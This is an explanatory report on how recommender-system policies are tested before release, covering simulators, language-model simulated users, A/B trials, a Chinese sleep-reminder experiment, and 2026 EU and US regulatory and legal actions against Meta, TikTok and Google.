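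Hsu and colleagues say that a simulator can provide useful evidence about a new policy if the simulator's training data are varied enough and the policy isn't radically different from earlier ones. They worry more about a simulator that underrates a good policy than about one that overrates a bad one, because a live test will expose the bad policy. This reasoning holds for selections, which a live test counts, but not for a change in people's tastes or a loss of sleep, which an ordinary live test would also miss.

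The simulated newcomers select artists and leave without rating the experience. If annoyance makes real people select fewer artists or stop sooner, the networks can learn that pattern from the data. But the simulation measures only engagement with a sign-up page, so it would not detect annoyance that does not change what people do there.

### Pinterest's training simulator

Pinterest's RecoMind used a simulator to train a policy as well as to test it. Ben Ayed and colleagues compared the trained policy with the ordinary ranker over 100,000 simulated sessions and then on 40 million real users.

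| Outcome | Change in simulation | Change in live test |
|---|---|---|
| Videos watched | +2.9% | +8.85% |
| Watched for 10 seconds or more | +9.1% | +15.81% |
| Videos saved | +4.8% | +3.69% |
| Videos hidden | −2.5% | Not reported |

The simulator correctly predicted the direction of all three changes in the live results. It underestimated the rise in viewing by a factor of about three and overestimated the rise in saves, which were the reward. But the share of watched videos that people saved rose by about 2% in the simulation and fell by about 5% in the live results. If a save is better evidence of value than a view, this share is the one ratio here that bears on the gap between engagement and value.

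The simulator's design may explain part of this. The reward was the simulator's prediction of a save, so a policy could do well in simulation by finding videos whose saves the simulator overestimated. The test sessions used the same simulator, so they could not detect this error. The team also omits hides from the live results, although hides are the closest of the four outcomes to a complaint.

### Language models as users

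Researchers have recently begun using large language models to simulate users. They give the model a description of a person, her history, and a page of recommendations, and it predicts what she would do next. It can also predict whether she would be satisfied, which a click predictor can't do, so its predictions would be very useful if they were accurate.

In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict what page follows each action, and to explain why a real person's choice suited them better than the alternatives. Given equal numbers of films that someone had and had not watched, the model sorted 82% of them correctly. The team also compared simulated users with the results of 55 past A/B tests, but only on the number of pages people visited. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) also used 55 past tests and the same outcome. Both studies asked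 another language model to judge how human the simulated behaviour seemed, but behaviour can seem human to a model and still differ from what real users do. In Bougie and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 prompted to act as a particular shopper matched only about 22% of people's real next actions, though newer models may do better.

Designers of these simulators have often tied simulated satisfaction to engagement. *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) used 20 simulated viewers and defined their satisfaction as the number of times they gave positive feedback. *Beyond Action Imitation* (2026) simulates people who see advertisements and has the model score their satisfaction from 1 to 4. Under its instructions, a click or a purchase normally means a score of at least 3, and the model must explain any exception, such as an accidental tap.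 Because this rule treats regretted clicks as exceptions, a simulator that uses it would report high satisfaction for almost any policy that gets clicks.

A language model that simulates users may not keep how active a user is separate from what she likes. Designers usually give each simulated user a set of preferences and a separate activity level, which is meant to control only how long she browses. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that the activity level also changed what the simulated users liked, and that this distorted evaluations based on their satisfaction. To find a gap between engagement and what users value, a company would need to simulate heavy users who dislike much of what they watch, and this error makes such users hard to represent.

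*SR-Agent* (2026), a system for online shopping, uses a language model as a simulated user. The model reviews a list or a whole session from the customer's point of view and reports specific problems, with evidence, instead of giving the policy an overall score. People can check each report and discard the mistaken ones. According to the paper, simulated users can still differ systematically from real ones, so a session with no reported problems isn't good evidence that the customer was happy.

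A company that already surveys its users could test a simulator's satisfaction scores by holding back some of the survey ratings from training and comparing them with the simulated users' ratings of the same videos. It would look closely at videos that real people finished but gave two stars, because a simulator that had only learned to equate finishing with liking would rate them too highly. To show that the simulator is also accurate for an unfamiliar policy, the company would need some ratings collected under a policy that was not in the training data, which requires showing that policy's recommendations to real people.

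## Live trials and legal risk assessments before full release

Most platforms first show a new policy to real people in an A/B test on a small share of traffic. A company might pick 1% of its users at random for the new policy, pick another 1% as a control group that keeps the old one, and compare the two after a week or two. Because the groups are random, any difference too large to be luck must come from the policy. The comparison needs no importance weights or simulated users, and it includes any change in people's tastes during the trial, which estimates from old logs leave out.

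An A/B test can directly reveal a gap between engagement and what users value, as long as the company measures both. If engagement is higher in the trial group than in the control group but satisfaction or wellbeing is lower, the company has found the harm before most users are exposed to it.

### How a trial can miss the gap

Companies usually base launch decisions on engagement, which they can measure far more precisely than satisfaction. Suppose each group in a trial has a million people who watch for an hour a day on average, with a standard deviation of an hour. The company would probably detect a change of 0.4%, or 14 seconds a day. If it also surveys everyone once and 2% answer, it has 20,000 answers from each group. With 70% of answers positive under the old policy, it would probably detect only a fall larger than about 1.3 percentage points. A policy that added half a minute of viewing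 a day and left one more viewer in 200 dissatisfied would usually look like a success.

Trials are also short. Suppose a new policy raises viewing by 2% among people who use the site but makes an extra 0.1% of them quit every week. After two weeks, total viewing is 1.8% higher than the control group's. It falls below the control group's after about 20 weeks and is 3% lower after a year. Facebook's feeds with fewer quality rules followed a similar course. Harm to sleep or mood may take just as long to build up, and it may never show in viewing figures.

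A third problem would remain even in a long trial with excellent surveys. The trial policy learns from data that the old policy mostly produced, so its behaviour may change once it supplies its own. In the earlier example, seeing a crash compilation at noon made the woman with the broken brake more likely to click another in the evening. Suppose the old policy shows a compilation on 10% of evenings, while the new one always follows a noon compilation with another. Let x be the new policy's share of the training data, and suppose both policies occasionally try a compilation at noon. The expected clicks that the learner sees are

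- repair video at noon: 0.99 + 0.01x
- compilation at noon: 0.94 + 0.36x.

The compilation has the higher return once x exceeds one seventh. In a trial on 1% of traffic, the policy normally shows repair videos at noon, and the company sees nothing wrong. After full release, x approaches 1 and the policy switches to showing all users compilations at noon, which hardly anyone saw it do during the trial.

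### Surveys, holdouts and separate training data

The company can address the first problem by making survey results part of the launch decision and collecting enough of them. In the example with a million people per group, asking everyone once a week for four weeks would produce 80,000 answers per group and reduce the smallest detectable fall to about 0.6 points. The company would also need to check that the two groups respond at similar rates.

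To measure slow effects, companies use holdout groups, which are small random shares of users who keep the old policy for months or years after everyone else has the new one. Comparing the two groups can show whether the new policy changes how many people quit, provided the company counts everyone it originally assigned and not just those still active. The company can also compare wellbeing by surveying both groups about sleep or regret.

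A holdout is limited as a safety check because nearly everyone has the new policy by the time the results arrive. The company could reverse the proportions and give the new policy to 1% of users for six months before full release, but few managers would want to wait that long for a gain that a two-week test had already shown.

Withholding a change can also put people at risk if the change is meant to protect them. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) recounts Bloomberg's reporting on an internal TikTok review. TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive design changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022 at age 16, was in that group. TikTok had shown him many videos about sadness and suicide. One case can't show whether the changes would have made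 a difference to him. But a company that already expects one version to be safer needs a strong reason to keep minors on the other.

A company can solve the problem of borrowed data, which surveys and holdouts do not, by training the trial model only on the trial group's logs and a control model only on the logs of an equally large control group. In the noon example, this makes x equal to 1 inside the trial, so the policy would start showing compilations while only a few people were exposed to it. YouTube's 2019 exploration test used a partial version of this design, since its two models shared most of their data.

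With full separation, a group of 1% of users would supply only a hundredth of the usual data. Both models would be worse than anything the company would release, and the trial policy might fail to learn the harmful strategy just because it had too few examples. A less demanding check would be to enlarge the trial in steps, such as 5%, 20% and 50% of users, retrain at each step, and see whether the recommendations change as the policy's share of the data grows. In the example, the switch would appear between the first and second steps.

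### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms suggests that even a small, temporary change can alter what a recommender learns. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

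Like most platforms, this one ranks videos by a weighted score of predicted responses. Between 1 and 5 in the morning, it added a constant to the score of every reminder for users in the treatment group:

score = f(user, video, context) + b.

The boost made a reminder more likely to reach the top 10 to 20 videos, but didn't force one into anyone's feed. It stopped once a user had received one reminder, so each person got at most one boosted video during the campaign. The average feed on the platform contains about 400 videos a day.

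The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform assigned 10% of its users to the treatment group and 90% to the control group. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 people from each group who were active on the first day. A reminder reached 18.5% of the treatment sample and 2.3% of the control sample. The changes below compare the full samples, including people who never saw a reminder.

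| Outcome | Campaign week | Following eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% |
| Total use of the app | +2.18% | +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no detectable difference |
| Time playing videos | +2.71% | Smaller gains that lasted several weeks |
| Time watching live streams | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% in the campaign week among people who saw a reminder because of the boost. That increase is relative to the control group's average, which includes many people who never open the app at night, so the rise relative to these viewers' own habits was probably smaller. About a third of the sample never used the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign. Among them, the treatment and control groups used the app equally, as expected if the boost worked only through late-night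 feeds.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It seldom showed these users such videos, so it had little data to correct its estimate. The campaign worked as forced exploration. Users responded to the reminders, their responses entered the training data, and the recommender showed them more of what it now predicted they would watch.

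The feeds changed in a way that fits this account. Over the following eight weeks, the share of recommendations rose by 3.9% for gaming videos and 2.5% for anime, and fell by 1.8% for cars and 2.4% for books. Categories gained more if they had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign.

People became more likely to watch what the system recommended in almost every category, with no clear relation to celebrities. If the reminders had instead worked as advertisements for celebrities, the increase should have been concentrated in celebrity-related videos. Luo and colleagues can't rule out that the reminders made people fonder of the app in general, but they note that live-stream viewing, which the feed's ranker doesn't control, stayed the same.

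The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence that use increased. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than the share for games. People who stay up later may also want different videos, which would change their feeds even if the system had made no mistakes beforehand. Luo and colleagues expected celebrity recommendations to change most for people who had previously seen a moderate number of them. The averages fit that prediction, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

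They also didn't measure sleep, satisfaction or wellbeing. Better matching may have made some people's evenings more enjoyable, but the campaign failed at the platform's stated goal of getting people to watch less at night.

An ordinary one-week A/B test would have caught the rise in late-night use, but a team that treated higher engagement as success would have seen it as a good result. The test would also have been too short to show that the rise lasted at least eight weeks after the reminders ended. Even in the longer comparison, the new responses could affect the control group's feeds, because the platform trains on everyone's responses together. Luo and colleagues think the control group's feeds shifted in the same direction, which would make the true effect larger than their estimates. Because only a tenth of users supplied the new responses, the experiment can't show what would happen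 if everyone did.

### What European law requires before release

The European Union's Digital Services Act adds an external check, and its strictest rules cover platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the systemic risks their services create, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and how their recommender systems contribute. They must do this at least once a year and before deploying any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks. Article 35 lists testing and adapting the recommender as one such measure.

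The rule about new functions could make the assessment a real test before release. But the Act doesn't define a critical impact, and the company is the first to judge whether a change would have one. A switch from click prediction to a policy with a horizon of weeks would probably qualify. Routine retraining probably wouldn't, although in the noon example retraining alone produces the harmful behaviour. The Act also doesn't specify which outcomes a company must measure, so it doesn't explicitly require companies to compare engagement with satisfaction or wellbeing.

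Platforms must publish their assessments and independent auditors' reports, but they may remove confidential information, such as the reward formula and A/B test results. Much of what outsiders know about how well the assessments cover ranking comes from the European Commission, which enforces the rules and can demand internal documents.

The European Commission's main complaint about Meta's assessments in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) is that they left out the design of the feed. The Commission says Meta did not consider how highly personalised recommendations, autoplay and infinite scroll increase the urge to keep scrolling. It also says Meta disregarded information about how long minors use the apps at night, and about how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. The Commission mentions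 no test of whether higher engagement left users better off, but its list of failings may omit other parts of the assessments.

A company can assess a risk every year without reducing it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns scam advertisements, describes a risk that Meta had identified but that stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual reports.

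### The Commission's cases on ranking

The July finding against Meta is preliminary. PPC Land notes that it imposes no penalty and opens a defence phase, in which Meta may examine the Commission's files and reply in writing. The Commission will also consult the European Board for Digital Services. If it then confirms its view, it can issue a non-compliance decision and fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

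Most of the Commission's proposed changes concern the interface. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to introduce effective screen-time breaks. But it also wants a less "engagement-oriented" recommender, which would mean changing the ranking objective. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis contestable and argues that the decision makes more sense as a strategic and symbolic act. Separately, the Commission issued preliminary findings in April on Meta's measures to keep out children under 13, and in July it was still investigating whether the apps' recommenders draw minors into "rabbit holes" of similar content.

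TikTok faced a similar finding in February, when the European Commission proposed that it limit infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender. A TikTok spokesperson called the Commission's description of the platform "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*), and the company promised to challenge it.

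The Commission issued further findings against TikTok in July, on the protection of minors' accounts, and a third set on 6 November that dealt much more directly with ranking. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it objects that the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told reporters that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform. They had deliberately chosen videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, because they were concerned about the effect of repetition. A survey that asks about one video at a time could miss this effect.

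According to Martin, the investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and studied TikTok's internal documents and data. One official said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also prevents outside researchers from checking them. The investigators concluded that TikTok's attempts to diversify the feed don't work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. TikTok did not immediately respond to Martin's request for comment, and it has the right to contest the evidence.

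The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want instead of how long they watch. Satisfaction models attempt a similar remedy, and like them, TikTok would have to predict most people's wishes from their behaviour. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September, would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Depending on how regulators interpret "solely", a platform might comply by adding a survey score to its ranking formula and giving it almost no weight.

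### The Los Angeles verdict and Meta's settlement

American courts have dealt more with the interface than with ranking. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the case of a woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child and later suffered from depression and anxiety (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%. According to Scientific American, the verdict concerned features such as infinite scroll on Instagram and autoplay on YouTube, and the companies' failure to warn users about risks. Google said it would appeal, and its spokesperson told Good Morning America that YouTube is "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site".

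The verdict settles who was responsible for one woman's injuries, based on the evidence in her trial. It doesn't show how the products affect users in general or whether a different ranking policy would have protected her.

Meta's settlement covers far more people. On 26 August, eight days after a federal trial began in California, Meta announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. The attorneys general had accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, and of misleading the public about the risks. The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) reports that 29 states had also brought claims about data from children under 13. When announcing the agreement, the California Attorney General said it was subject to court approval. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement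 with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

Meta (2026) puts the payment at about $18 billion over ten years. About $5.3 billion of that depends on YouTube and TikTok making matching payments and adopting a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks. Meta presents the agreement as an extension of its earlier work to protect teenagers. It says the measures will be fully effective only if its competitors adopt them too, because teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another.

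| Case | What it concerns in ranking | What it concerns elsewhere | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, February | Adapting the recommender | Infinite scroll, screen-time breaks | Preliminary finding |
| Los Angeles, March | – | Infinite scroll, autoplay, failure to warn | Jury verdict; Google plans to appeal |
| Facebook and Instagram, July | A less engagement-oriented recommender | Autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications, breaks | Preliminary finding |
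| Meta and US states, August | Option of a feed without personalisation | Two-hour limit, night block, school-hours notifications, autoplay switch, age checks | Settlement awaiting court approval |
| TikTok, November | Stated wishes instead of viewing time | – | Preliminary finding |

The settlement's main provision on ranking lets teenagers choose a feed that Meta's recommender doesn't personalise, and lets parents require it. Meta says none of the terms changes the reward used to train the personalised feed. A two-hour limit reduces the reward available from a teenager who would otherwise watch for four hours, but the recommender can still increase its reward by bringing a light user up to the limit every day.

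Some teenagers may also not want the alternative. Larry Magid, an online-safety advocate who sits on Meta's safety advisory council, switched his own Facebook feed to chronological order, found it boring and switched back. Meta pays his organisation for serving on advisory councils, but his experience is plausible, and the Twitter audit also found that people slightly preferred ranked tweets overall. In *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026), Magid suggests keeping recommendations but making them less aggressive, with more weight on the friends, communities and interests that people have chosen.

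An independent auditor will test Meta's compliance with the settlement every year for five years. One term requires a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. The auditor can check that the prompt appears, but its effect on viewing will depend partly on what the recommender learns from teenagers' responses, as may have happened with the sleep reminders. Meta has also agreed to share data from consenting users with a new independent research foundation, which could compare teenagers' app use with their reports of how they sleep and feel.
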